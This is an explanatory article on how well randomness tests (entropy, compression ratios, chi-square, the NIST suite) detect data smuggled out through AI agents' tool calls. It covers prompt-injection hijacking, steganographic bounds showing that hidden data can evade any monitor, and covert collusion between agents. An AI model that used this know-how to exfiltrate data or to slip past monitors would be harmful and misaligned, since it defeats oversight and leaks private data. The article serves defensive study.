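# What statistical randomness tests can and cannot reveal about data smuggled in agent tool calls

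## How data can leave in a tool call, and what the tests measure

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, so that its output can run a web search, query a database or send an email. Each of these actions sends text or files to an outside system, and the text can contain data that should not have been sent. Security engineers call the unauthorised movement of data out of a system exfiltration. Many organisations guard against it with data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing data and flags or blocks what should not leave.

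Some DLP rules look for specific content, such as card numbers, and miss it once the data is in another form. Randomness tests, which use mathematics decades older than AI agents, ignore a message's meaning. They measure how evenly it uses its characters, how much it shrinks under compression, and how closely its character counts match a reference. The hope is that disguised data will differ from ordinary messages on these measures.

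### The tool call

A language model produces only text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model outputs a structured request, a separate program carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model may make another request. This structured request, called a tool call, contains the name of a tool and a set of arguments, which are the values the tool needs.

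The sample call in the July release post of the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, an open standard for connecting models to tools, is a search for otters. Without its technical wrapping it looks like this:

`{"name": "search", "arguments": {"q": "otters"}}`

The tool is `search`, and its one argument, `q`, contains a six-letter animal name. The content of one outgoing message is its payload. This payload looks innocent, but the format doesn't restrict `q` to animal names. The sample weather tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) takes a `location`, described as a city name or zip code. That description is only advice to the model. A program can use the tool's formal definition to check only that the value is a string, so a stolen password would pass.

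Who can test a tool call's arguments, and when, depends on where the tool runs. For most tools, the customer's own application executes the call, so it can run a randomness test on the readable arguments before anything leaves. Anthropic's servers, however, run the web search and web fetch tools on its platform, and in the common case the operation has finished by the time the application receives a record of it. The customer can test those calls afterwards but cannot block them based on the result. A monitor further out on the network sees even ordinary text as random data, because HTTPS encrypts the whole message.

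The July version of MCP also puts the tool's name in a message header, so that a gateway can route a call without parsing its body. But the arguments normally stay in the body, so a gateway still has to parse the body to run a randomness test on them.

### Why an agent can leak

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a similar definition. The attack works because the user's and the attacker's instructions reach the model as one sequence of text, and models cannot reliably distinguish them by source.

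An injected instruction is most dangerous in an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination the developer Simon Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An email assistant has all three from the start, because it can read a private mailbox, receive messages from strangers, and send mail. Willison adds that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different makers, so a user may create the dangerous combination without noticing. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that the attack surface widens as agents gain more tools and more outside data sources.

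OpenAI describes the same structure with two terms from older security engineering. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Randomness tests apply only at the sink, when the agent tries to send something, so they don't stop it from reading a malicious email.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has listed this threat since September 2025 as technique AML.T0086, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". According to the entry, "Sensitive information can be encoded into the tool's input parameters" and sent to an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls, as part of an action that looks legitimate. The variants include sending emails, editing documents, updating customer records and generating images. MITRE grades the technique "Realized", its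 label for attacks that have occurred outside the laboratory.

That entry refers to tools that can perform write operations. Willison includes any tool that makes a web request, because whoever runs the server receives the requested address, which can carry data. By that standard the otter search sends data out, even though the user thinks of it as looking something up. Willison's broader definition seems the right one for deciding which calls to inspect.

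MITRE also uses the word "encoded" loosely. AML.T0086 covers an agent that copies a customer's address in plain English into an email to the attacker, as well as one that sends a block of scrambled characters. The plain English contains nothing that a randomness test would flag.

### Encoding, compression and encryption

How the sender processed the data affects what a test can detect. Encoding, compression and encryption change the statistics in quite different ways, though people often use the words interchangeably.

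Encoding rewrites data in another alphabet, and anyone who knows the scheme can reverse it without a key. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) describes the usual schemes. Base16, or hexadecimal, writes each byte (eight bits, with 256 possible values) as two characters from a set of sixteen, which doubles the length. Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64, which makes the data about 33 percent longer, according to the 1992 email standard that Fourmilab excerpts. These schemes exist because many channels accept only text. MCP messages are one such channel, and they routinely carry images and audio as Base64.

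Encoding does not make data more random. If a customer list contains the same surname forty times, its hexadecimal version contains the same string of characters forty times.

Compression removes that kind of repetition. A lossless compressor replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. The output uses the 256 byte values fairly evenly, since any strong pattern left in it could have been compressed further. It is still not quite random noise, because most formats begin with fixed identifying bytes and practical compressors leave some structure behind. Anyone with the right program can decompress the output.

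Encryption scrambles data using a secret key and barely changes its length. A sound modern cipher produces bytes that look statistically random to anyone without the key, whether the input was a novel or a file full of zeros.

DLP software looks for this evenness. Casino, Choo and Patsakis (2019), in *HEDGE*, a study of network traffic, observe that encrypted data is more uniform than unencrypted data, but that compressed files, MP3s and PDFs also score high on entropy, which makes entropy unreliable wherever such files are common. A high score is evidence that somebody compressed or encrypted something, which people often do for reasons unrelated to theft.

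Data can also go through more than one of these operations. A photograph inside an MCP message, for example, has usually been compressed by the camera or phone and then encoded in Base64. The encoded text uses a 64-character alphabet, while the decoded bytes are nearly random. The same test can give very different results on the encoded text and the decoded bytes, so testers need to report which one they measured.

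### Entropy

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits per symbol needed to describe data, given how often each symbol occurs:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the data that one symbol makes up, and the sum runs over every distinct symbol. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits. (Some references, including the American standards agency's guide to randomness testing described below, write the formula with natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

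The payload from the otter search is a six-letter word, short enough to work through by hand. The letter t appears twice, so its share is 2/6, and o, e, r and s appear once each, so each has a share of 1/6.

- The letter t contributes 1/3 × log₂ 3, or 0.333 × 1.585 = 0.528.
- Each of the other four letters contributes 1/6 × log₂ 6, or 0.167 × 2.585 = 0.431, and together they contribute 1.723.

The total is 2.25 bits per character. Rearranging the letters doesn't change it, because the formula uses only the count of each letter. Entropy is therefore a weaker measure of randomness than its reputation suggests. For example, the sixteen hexadecimal digits written in order, from 0 to f, get the maximum score for hexadecimal even though the sequence isn't random.

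The maximum depends on the alphabet. With k symbols available, entropy peaks at log₂ k, when every symbol is equally common.

| Form of the data | Symbols available | Entropy ceiling | Length compared with the original bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 16 | 4 bits per character | 2 times |
| Base64 | 64 | 6 bits per character | about 1.33 times |
| Raw bytes | 256 | 8 bits per byte | unchanged |

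Ordinary English prose scores a little over 4 bits per character on letter frequencies alone, while a long random key written in hexadecimal cannot exceed 4. A scanner with one threshold for all text would therefore flag the prose before the key. A sensible scanner identifies which alphabet a string uses and applies a separate threshold for each.

Length also limits the score. No eight-character string, not even a random password, can score more than 3 bits, and "New York" scores exactly 3 because its eight characters are all different.

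Real messages usually score below the ceilings. In one of the Model Context Protocol's weather examples, the server pauses the lookup to ask for a username and sends a string that the client must return with its answer. The first 31 characters of that string are Base64 for a 23-character record of the location, New York. By the formula above, the plain record scores 3.97 bits per character and the Base64 version scores 4.39, still far below the Base64 ceiling of 6. The client's reply therefore contains Base64 even though nobody is hiding data.

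### Compression tests

A compression test runs a payload through a lossless compressor and compares the sizes:

ratio = compressed size ÷ original size

A ratio near 1 means the compressor found almost no structure, and a low ratio means it found a lot. Some tools report the inverse, so a "high compression ratio" can mean either, and readers have to check which fraction the tool uses.

The main advantage of compression over entropy as a test is that its result depends on the order of the characters. If the sequence of sixteen hexadecimal digits is repeated a hundred times, the entropy is still the full 4 bits per character, but a compressor reduces the string to almost nothing.

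Encoding also affects the compression ratio. A Base64 character occupies eight bits in a message but carries at most six, so a good compressor can shrink even perfectly random data in Base64 to about 0.75 of its encoded size. For hexadecimal, the ratio is about 0.5. A defender who flags only ratios near 1 will therefore miss encoded data, and needs either to decode the text first or to set a separate threshold for each encoding.

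Compressors also add bookkeeping bytes to their output. The common library zlib turns the six bytes of "otters" into fourteen, a ratio of 2.3. Taken at face value, that ratio would make the word look more random than ciphertext.

### Distributional tests

A distributional test compares the symbols in a payload with those expected from a reference. The standard tool is the chi-square statistic:

χ² = Σ (o − e)² ÷ e

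For byte counts, the chi-square sum has 256 terms, one for each possible byte value, where o is the observed count and e is the expected count. If the reference is uniform noise, e is the same for every value, so a payload of 2,560 bytes should contain each value about ten times. In truly random bytes the counts vary around ten, which gives a chi-square of around 255, give or take a few dozen.

Now suppose the 2,560 bytes are Base64 text that encodes random data. Only 64 of the 256 possible byte values occur, about 40 times each. Each of these adds about 90 to the score, and each of the 192 missing values adds 10, for a total of about 7,680. That is far above the score for random bytes. If the test counted only the 64 characters in Base64's alphabet, the text would score about 63, the same as random characters from that alphabet.

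A defender can take the expected counts from last month's ordinary tool calls instead of from noise. A payload is then suspicious if it differs from the reference, whereas a payload compared with noise is suspicious if it matches closely. Comparing with ordinary calls is more useful because a defender cares more about whether a payload is unusual for that tool than whether it looks random, but it requires a good record of what the tool usually receives.

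The best-known collection of randomness tests is SP 800-22 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010). It describes fifteen tests on sequences of bits. The simplest checks whether ones and zeros are about equally common. Others check the lengths of runs of identical bits, periodic patterns, or how often short blocks of bits recur. Each test produces a P-value, the probability that a perfect random generator would produce a sequence less random than the one under test. If the P-value falls below a chosen level, typically between 0.001 and 0.01, the tester concludes that the sequence is not random.

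Many of the tests assume between a thousand and ten million bits, but the otter search supplies only 48. Written in the usual character code, "otters" has 27 ones and 21 zeros. The simplest test gives it a P-value of about 0.39, so the word passes as random, because 48 bits are too few for that imbalance to fail the test.

NIST built the suite to catch faulty random number generators, which are flagged when their sequences fail, but a DLP filter looking for hidden ciphertext flags sequences that pass. This changes what the test's error rates mean. The 1 percent level in the NIST procedure is the rate at which truly random data fails by chance, so in a DLP filter it is a rate of missed detections. It doesn't measure how many harmless payloads the filter will flag. Some of those will be structured data that passes as random, which is a statistical error. Others will really be random, so the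 test makes no statistical error in passing them.

Another approach uses a language model to compare the text with ordinary language. The model assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment, given what came before it. Perplexity summarises how improbable the text was on average. A perplexity of 20 means that the text was as improbable as if each word or fragment had been picked at random from 20 equally likely options. A block of Base64 scores much higher than a normal English sentence. Unlike byte counts, perplexity reflects grammar and word order. It is also high for part numbers, unusual surnames and languages that were rare in the model's training data, so it measures unfamiliarity as much as randomness.

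All of these tests are run on the content of a payload. Information can also pass through a covert channel, which is something not meant to carry it, such as the timing of messages or the choice between two ordinary words. If the information is in the timing, the payload may contain nothing for a test to detect.

### Two questions for the evidence

A defender considering one of these tests needs to know whether it flags smuggled data and what share of harmless items it flags, which is its false-positive rate. Neither measure is enough alone, because a test could catch all smuggled data by flagging everything, or avoid false positives by flagging nothing.

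Ordinary tool calls are full of strings that look random by design, so the harmless data used to evaluate a test needs to be chosen as carefully as the smuggled data. For example, the Model Context Protocol has no built-in sessions, so a server that keeps track of a shopping basket returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. If the server does not authenticate its users, the specification recommends an identifier with plenty of entropy and suggests a UUIDv4, which is a long random number written in hexadecimal. Evaluating a test with only English prose as the harmless data does not show how it handles such identifiers.

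Researchers often answer both questions with one number, the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over every possible threshold, while a working filter runs at just one. If attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate at that threshold can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

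## What theory says a randomness test can decide

Some questions about randomness tests can be answered mathematically, without experiments. A randomness test uses only a payload's characters, so it cannot separate two kinds of payload whose characters follow the same statistics, and it has little evidence when the payload is short. Most of these limits also apply to tests not yet invented.

### Ciphertext and keys look alike

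A cipher is secure by the usual standard if, without the key, no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish its output from random bits noticeably better than guessing. A randomness test that could do so would break the cipher, which would be a much more important result than an improved DLP filter.

NIST applied this standard when it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that now protects much of the internet's traffic. *Randomness Testing of the Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Algorithms* (Soto, 1999) describes the first round. NIST prepared nine kinds of data for each of fifteen candidate ciphers, about 29 billion bits in total, and ran statistical tests on sequences of about a million bits each. Some of the inputs were highly orderly, such as 128-bit blocks with at most two ones. Nine candidates showed no deviation from randomness, including Rijndael,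 which became the AES. Five showed small deviations that Soto considered inconclusive. Only HPC failed clearly, and cryptanalysts had already found a flaw in how it used its keys. If these tests can't find a pattern in a million bits of Rijndael output, they won't find one in a short tool argument encrypted the same way.

Secret keys and session identifiers are also random by design. A piece of ciphertext, a new key and a shopping-basket identifier of the recommended kind are practically indistinguishable by content if they share the same alphabet and length, although some identifiers have a few fixed characters that give away their format. A test can correctly report that each one looks random, but that result is equally likely for all three, so it doesn't help a defender decide which of them is in the payload.

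Even a test that identified a string perfectly could not determine whether it was being stolen. A company's payment key belongs in a call to the payment provider but not in a call to a stranger's server. The characters are identical in both calls, so any test of content alone must give both the same score. To tell them apart, a defender needs other information, such as the destination or the tool's usual purpose.

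This limit applies only to well-encrypted data and random keys. Encoding and compression both leave some of the data's structure, which a test can find. Ciphertext can also be sent in a file with a recognisable header, but a filter that detects the header is identifying the file format, which doesn't depend on how random the contents are.

### The purpose and status of the NIST suite

NIST's SP 800-22 (Rukhin et al.) was written for checking random number generators, and even for that purpose it describes its tests only as a possible first step. It warns that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use, and that testing cannot replace cryptanalysis. Each test checks for one kind of pattern, and there are infinitely many kinds, so no finite set of tests is complete.

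After a review that began in August 2021, NIST (2022) decided to revise the document and said it would reject the use of the suite for assessing cryptographic random number generators. It also plans to address support for shorter sequences, which would matter to anyone who wants to run the tests on tool calls. NIST had not started the draft when it made the decision in April 2022.

NIST's download page, last updated in February 2026, still offers the April 2010 edition. In *Testing the Tests*, Riesinger and Fuß (2025) found imprecise constants and incorrect worked examples in that edition, as well as bugs in the official software. They published the list to help with what they called the ongoing revision. A DLP product that uses the suite therefore relies on a document with known errors for a purpose outside its stated scope. These problems don't make the product's results worthless, but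 NIST's name is not evidence that the tests can detect data theft.

### A compressor gives only an upper bound

Compression seems to offer a more fundamental measure because it looks for any pattern that would shorten the data, but it can only put an upper bound on a payload's information content. In theory, that content is the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the payload, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, and no general method can calculate it. The upper bound is the compressed size plus the fixed size of the decompressor. The true value may be lower, because a shorter description than the compressor's may exist.

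A compressor can miss a description far shorter than its own output. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long stream that looks random. Rukhin and colleagues point out that reproducing the stream requires saving only the seed. A megabyte of good pseudorandom output has a compression ratio of about 1, although a short program and its seed would regenerate every byte. The ratio shows only that this compressor found no pattern, not that none exists. A low ratio is more conclusive because the compressor has found a shorter description.

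A defender could use the upper bound to limit how much data leaves through a tool. If a payload compresses to 200 bytes, its characters cannot convey more than about 200 bytes of arbitrary data, because too few payloads compress that far to represent every possible longer secret. This limit would help against the theft of a whole customer database but not of one AES key, which is at most 32 bytes long.

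### Short strings carry little evidence

A string of n characters gets its highest possible entropy score, log₂ n bits per character, when all its characters are different, as in "New York". A 16-character string can score at most 4 bits per character, and a 32-character string at most 5, however its sender produced it. Only a string of at least 64 characters can reach the Base64 maximum of 6.

Random strings usually score below even these limits, because some characters repeat by chance. If a generator picks 16 characters at random from the Base64 alphabet, each choice has 6 bits of entropy, but the string scores about 3.8 on average. Sixteen random hexadecimal digits average about 3.2. The search query "flight to Madrid" also has 16 characters, four of which occur twice, and it scores 3.5. A filter that ranked payloads by entropy would therefore usually rank this query as more suspicious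 than the random hexadecimal string.

Casino and colleagues also note that estimating entropy is ineffective when there are few samples. Formulas exist to correct the average bias in short samples, but they cannot recover information that the sample lacks, and the scores of individual short strings still vary widely.

The chi-square test has a similar problem, because testers usually compare its result with a standard curve that is a good approximation only if the expected count in each bin is large enough. A common rule of thumb is at least five, so a test over all 256 byte values needs 5 × 256 = 1,280 bytes. For a 16-byte argument, the expected count in each bin is only 0.06. Any such argument with no repeated byte scores exactly 240, close to the average of 255 for random data, whether it contains a key or an ordinary phrase. A test restricted to one alphabet needs only 320 characters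 for Base64 or 80 for hexadecimal, but many search terms and account numbers are shorter than that.

Harder distinctions require even more data. Casino and colleagues describe a study of streaming media in which researchers needed more than 380 KB to reliably separate encrypted from compressed data with a chi-square test. NIST recommends using its suite's spectral test, which looks for periodic patterns, only on sequences of 1,000,000 bits (125,000 bytes).

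Rukhin and colleagues explain that fixing any two of a test's sample size and its two error rates determines the third. With a short payload, a defender who adjusts the threshold to reduce one kind of error therefore has to accept more of the other. Combining many calls gives a longer sample, but most of it will be harmless data, and a single 32-byte key makes almost no difference to the statistics of a day's traffic.

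### Hiding data in ordinary traffic

A payload can contain hidden data without looking random. Steganography conceals a message inside something that looks ordinary. In the traditional illustration, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. They fail if the warden suspects that the letters contain anything hidden. With tool calls, a hijacked agent is Alice, the attacker's server is Bob, and the DLP filter is the warden.

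Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical decision. Innocent messages follow one probability distribution, P, and messages with hidden content follow another, Q. The warden reads a message and has to decide which distribution it came from. Relative entropy measures how different the two are:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) log₂ [P(m) ÷ Q(m)]

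The sum, taken over every possible message m, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Cachin calls the hiding scheme ε-secure if the sum is at most ε bits.

From this definition comes a limit on every possible detector. Relative entropy has the property that no calculation on the messages can increase it, so processing never makes the two distributions easier to tell apart than they were at the start. A detector is just such a calculation, with two possible results, alarm and no alarm. Let α be its probability of a false alarm on an innocent message and β its probability of missing an altered one. The relative entropy between its results on the two kinds of message cannot exceed ε:

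α log₂ [α ÷ (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) ÷ β] ≤ ε

If the detector never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the first term disappears. That leaves log₂ (1/β) ≤ ε, which rearranges to β ≥ 2^(−ε). With ε at 1 bit, for example, a detector with no false alarms must miss at least half of the altered messages. Solving the inequality for other values gives the highest share that any detector could catch:

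| ε, in bits per message | Most it can catch with no false alarms | Most it can catch with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 97% | 97% |

These ceilings apply equally to an entropy threshold, a compressor and a language model that measures perplexity, because the proof does not depend on how the detector works. They depend on how much the altered messages differ from the channel's normal traffic. A long block of Base64 in the `location` field of a weather tool is easy to catch because normal calls almost never contain one, but the same block may be unremarkable in a tool that accepts images. If a search query carrying hidden data looks like any other search query, ε is small, and a better test cannot raise the ceiling.

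If text carrying a hidden message has the same distribution as a language model's normal output, no statistical test can distinguish the two. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) restates this result for people who monitor language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes several provably undetectable schemes that preserve this distribution.

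What a randomness test can decide depends on what normal traffic looks like. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a study of hidden channels in language models, notes that classical definitions of security are relative to that traffic and to the observer's capabilities. In Cachin's extreme example, perfectly encrypted messages are undetectable in a channel that normally carries uniformly random bits, but "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" Cachin considers the crucial issue to be how accurately the model describes real data.

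For tool calls, nobody knows the true distribution of innocent traffic. A defender has only a log of past calls, which may be incomplete and goes out of date when someone adds a tool. The defender therefore cannot calculate ε for a live system, and a real detector will usually do worse than the theoretical limit. Attackers have a similar problem, because they must imitate traffic they may never have seen. The theorem shows that some hidden data is undetectable, but not how much of the data attackers actually hide is undetectable.

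A defender can also change what counts as normal. If a weather tool accepts only names from a fixed list of cities, a sender can hide very little in one call. Context helps for the same reason. A request for Oslo's weather is odd if the user asked about Lima, even though "Oslo" is an ordinary word.

Repeated messages help the defender too. If the messages are independent and the sender hides data in all of them, their relative entropies add. At 0.1 bits per message, a detector with no false alarms must miss at least 93 percent of single messages. For a batch of 100 messages, the total is 10 bits and the minimum miss rate falls to about 0.1 percent. The defender benefits only if they know which messages belong together and a good enough test exists. If ε is zero, collecting more messages does not help.

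### Detection limits for agents

Ghanem (2026) applies the same theory to AI agents in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. The paper covers collusion, where agents from different organisations secretly coordinate, for example to fix the winner of an auction. The monitor can record messages, tool calls and timing but cannot access the models. A company that inspects an agent's tool calls from the outside is in much the same position, so the same mathematics applies.

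Ghanem uses a simpler ceiling, in which TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of altered traffic that the monitor catches:

TPR ≤ α + √(ε/2)

Here ε is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An alarm is an event, so a monitor's true-positive rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. By Pinsker's inequality, that difference is at most √(ε/2). If ε is 0.005 nats, a monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm rate can catch at most 6 percent of the altered traffic.

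This formula is easier to use than Cachin's inequality but less exact. For 0.1 bits and a 1 percent false alarm rate, it limits the catch rate to about 20 percent, while Cachin's inequality limits it to less than 10 percent.

The ceiling on the monitor's margin over chance falls further if it can inspect only some of the traffic. For independent messages, Ghanem multiplies ε by the fraction that the monitor observes. The ceiling depends on the square root of ε, so it is half as high for a monitor that can read only a quarter of the calls. This matters when some of an agent's tools run on another company's servers and the defender doesn't receive a full record.

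Ghanem also proposes a "detection-capacity frontier", a rate of hidden data, in bits per round of interaction, below which no outside test does better than chance and above which detection becomes feasible. He argues that a sender who hides more data per round generally has to distort the traffic more, which raises ε. That is plausible, but the paper seems to get the effect of adding tools backwards. Ghanem says that giving agents more tools lowers the frontier, because the sender can spread the same data over more places and distort each one less. By the paper's own definition, this should raise the frontier, since higher rates would escape detection.

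Nobody has measured where the frontier lies. The numbers in Ghanem's results tables are labelled placeholders for future experiments, so the paper contributes a theoretical limit and a plan for testing it. Some of its practical suggestions follow from the theory alone. Tools that accept only structured arguments and convert them to a standard form leave less room for hidden data than tools that accept free text. Linking an agent's sessions would let a monitor accumulate weak evidence across them instead of starting from zero each time.

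### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, ten of them harmful. A filter that catches all ten but has a 1 percent false-positive rate will also flag about 10,000 harmless calls, so only about one in a thousand of its alerts will be real.

The share of alerts that are real is the filter's precision. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula, where π is the share of items that are harmful and FPR is the false-positive rate:

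precision = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In the example, π is 0.00001, so the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-positive rate is also tiny. The filter already catches every attack, so its detection rate cannot improve. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about one in 100,000.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. If a detector caught 70 percent of the harmful records and had a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 per record, 58 percent of its alarms would be real. Catching every harmful record would raise that to about two thirds.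 At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2 percent of the alarms would be real even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector more than missed attacks do, and expected that staff who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all.

Axelsson's intrusion rate and the rate of ten in a million above are both assumptions. Companies rarely know how many of their agents' calls are harmful. But even if harmful calls were a hundred times as common, at one in a thousand, a test that caught every one, with a 1 percent false positive rate, would still raise ten false alarms for every real one.

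Detectors built for agents have the same difficulty. Abbasi and colleagues tested several that score the record of a whole session, including which tools the agent called and how often. One had an AUC of 0.879, but with thresholds set in advance and an assumed attack rate of 2 percent of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Changing only the proportion of difficult harmless sessions moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The tested detectors were not randomness tests, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter.

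*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, reports how many attacks each detector catches at a 1 percent false-positive rate, because a system that screens every tool output will see far more harmless outputs than malicious ones. Even 1 percent may be too high for a filter on outgoing calls.

Random identifiers in ordinary calls limit how low a randomness test's false-positive rate can go. If 1 percent of a company's harmless calls contain a long random identifier, a test that reliably flags long random strings will have a false-positive rate of at least 1 percent, however good its statistics are.

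The test can still be useful when combined with other evidence. In the million-call example, an alert raises the odds of harm by a factor of 100, from about one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Suppose the company also flags calls to unfamiliar destinations, which include all the harmful calls but only 1 percent of the harmless ones. If the two signals are independent, about 100 harmless calls will trigger both, along with the ten harmful ones, and an analyst could review those 110 alerts. But if a new service uses an unfamiliar address and also requires random identifiers, the signals are not independent, and the list will be longer.

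## What experiments on encrypted and compressed files found

Compressed files are probably the most common harmless data that looks random. Photographs, videos, PDFs and modern Office documents all contain compressed data, and people often attach them to messages. A filter that looks for ciphertext in outgoing files has to distinguish it from all of these. This is possible in principle because practical compressors leave some structure in their output.

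Most of the researchers who have run randomness tests on encrypted and compressed files wanted to detect ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Others worked on network monitoring or digital forensics, where investigators recover pieces of files from damaged disks. None of these experiments involved an AI agent, but an agent's attachments come in the same file formats.

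### Longer samples are easier to classify

HEDGE, the 2019 traffic classifier from Casino and colleagues, uses fixed thresholds rather than machine learning. To test it, the researchers collected images, PDFs, books, music, video and programs. They encrypted each file with AES or Camellia, a comparable cipher, and compressed it with ZIP, RAR, BZIP2 or GZIP. They cut the results into pieces of 1 to 64 KB to simulate network packets, and tested equal numbers of encrypted and compressed pieces.

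HEDGE labels a piece as encrypted only if it passes every check. Its chi-square score against uniform noise must be close to the random average of 255 and must not be among the highest or lowest 1 percent of scores that random data would produce. The piece must also pass three tests from the NIST suite:

- The frequency test within a block checks whether each block of bits has about as many ones as zeros.
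- The cumulative sums test adds 1 for every one and subtracts 1 for every zero, then checks how far the running total strays from zero.
- The approximate entropy test compares how often overlapping bit patterns of one length occur with how often patterns one bit longer occur.

Shannon entropy is not among the checks, because in the researchers' own trials it only separated uncompressed files from the rest.

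The table shows results at the loosest published setting. The paper gives errors as shares of all pieces, and the last two columns convert them to shares of each kind of piece.

| Size of piece | Accuracy | Encrypted pieces caught | Compressed pieces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 68.7% | 93% | 56% |
| 2 KB | 75.5% | 93% | 42% |
| 4 KB | 81.7% | 94% | 30% |
| 8 KB | 86.2% | 93% | 21% |
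| 16 KB | 89.9% | 94% | 14% |
| 32 KB | 92.8% | 93% | 8% |
| 64 KB | 94.7% | 94% | 4% |

The share of encrypted pieces caught hardly changes with length, because ciphertext looks equally random at any length. The improvement on longer pieces comes from fewer false positives. Compressed data is slightly uneven, but 1 KB is too little data to show it. HEDGE's strictest published setting reduces the false-positive rate at 1 KB to 29 percent but catches only 53 percent of the encrypted pieces.

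Entropy scores show how slight the unevenness is. De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2020), in *ENCOD*, measured fragments of encrypted files and of seven compressed formats. These are some of the medians, in bits per byte:

| Fragment length | AES-encrypted | ZIP | JPEG | MP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 7.591 | 7.584 | 7.548 | 7.527 |
| 2 KB | 7.908 | 7.904 | 7.873 | 7.838 |
| 8 KB | 7.978 | 7.975 | 7.945 | 7.918 |

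Length affects the score far more than encryption does. The median score for encrypted data rises by 0.39 bits between 512 bytes and 8 KB, while the gap between encrypted data and ZIP is never more than 0.007 bits. Even a threshold chosen for one length does badly. At 2 KB, a threshold of 7.908 would catch about half of the encrypted fragments but also flag more than a quarter of the ZIP fragments.

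### False positives depend on the file format

At the University of Kent, Pont, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, in *Why Current Statistical Approaches to Ransomware Detection Fail* (2020), tested whole files instead of fragments. They calculated five statistics for 84,327 files and counted how many harmless files fell within the range expected of random data:

- Entropy of at least 7.99 bits per byte.
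- A chi-square score of at most 293.25, which random data exceeds 5 percent of the time.
- An arithmetic mean of the byte values within 1 percent of 127.5, the midpoint of 0 and 255.
- A Monte Carlo estimate of pi within about 1 percent of the true value. The program reads the bytes as the coordinates of points in a square and estimates pi from the share that land inside a circle.
- A serial correlation, between each byte and the next, of between −0.01 and 0.01.

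The table gives the percentage of harmless files that each statistic flagged. The rows for compressed documents use each program's highest compression level.

| Harmless files | Entropy | Chi-square | Mean | Pi | Serial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG images | 0.3 | 0 | 17.7 | 23.0 | 9.2 |
| PNG images | 46.8 | 0.2 | 51.9 | 47.8 | 7.4 |
| WebP images from the web | 67.7 | 45.4 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
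| Documents compressed with BZip2 | 39.0 | 6.4 | 40.1 | 40.9 | 14.4 |
| Documents compressed with GZip | 40.6 | 26.3 | 47.8 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| Documents compressed with LZMA | 51.6 | 92.0 | 86.5 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

No statistic worked on every format. Chi-square appeared to work very well on JPEG and PNG, but it flagged 92 percent of the files compressed with LZMA, the method behind the 7z and xz archive formats. It barely distinguished these from encrypted files, of which it flagged 95 percent (the cut-off excludes the other 5 percent by design). Entropy missed 24 percent of the encrypted files.

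WebP, a newer web image format, caused the most trouble among the images. When Pont and colleagues converted their JPEGs to WebP without loss of detail, chi-square flagged at most 0.5 percent of the results, but it flagged between 43 and 77 percent when they used lossy compression, which discards some detail to save space. The pictures were the same, so a company could overwhelm a filter that had worked well for years by changing how it saves its images.

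The 84,327 files are less varied than their number suggests. They come from about 5,000 originals, because the researchers compressed each of 1,975 documents at 28 settings and converted 2,004 images to WebP at 12 settings. Each row of the table is based on about a thousand files, which is still plenty to establish differences this large.

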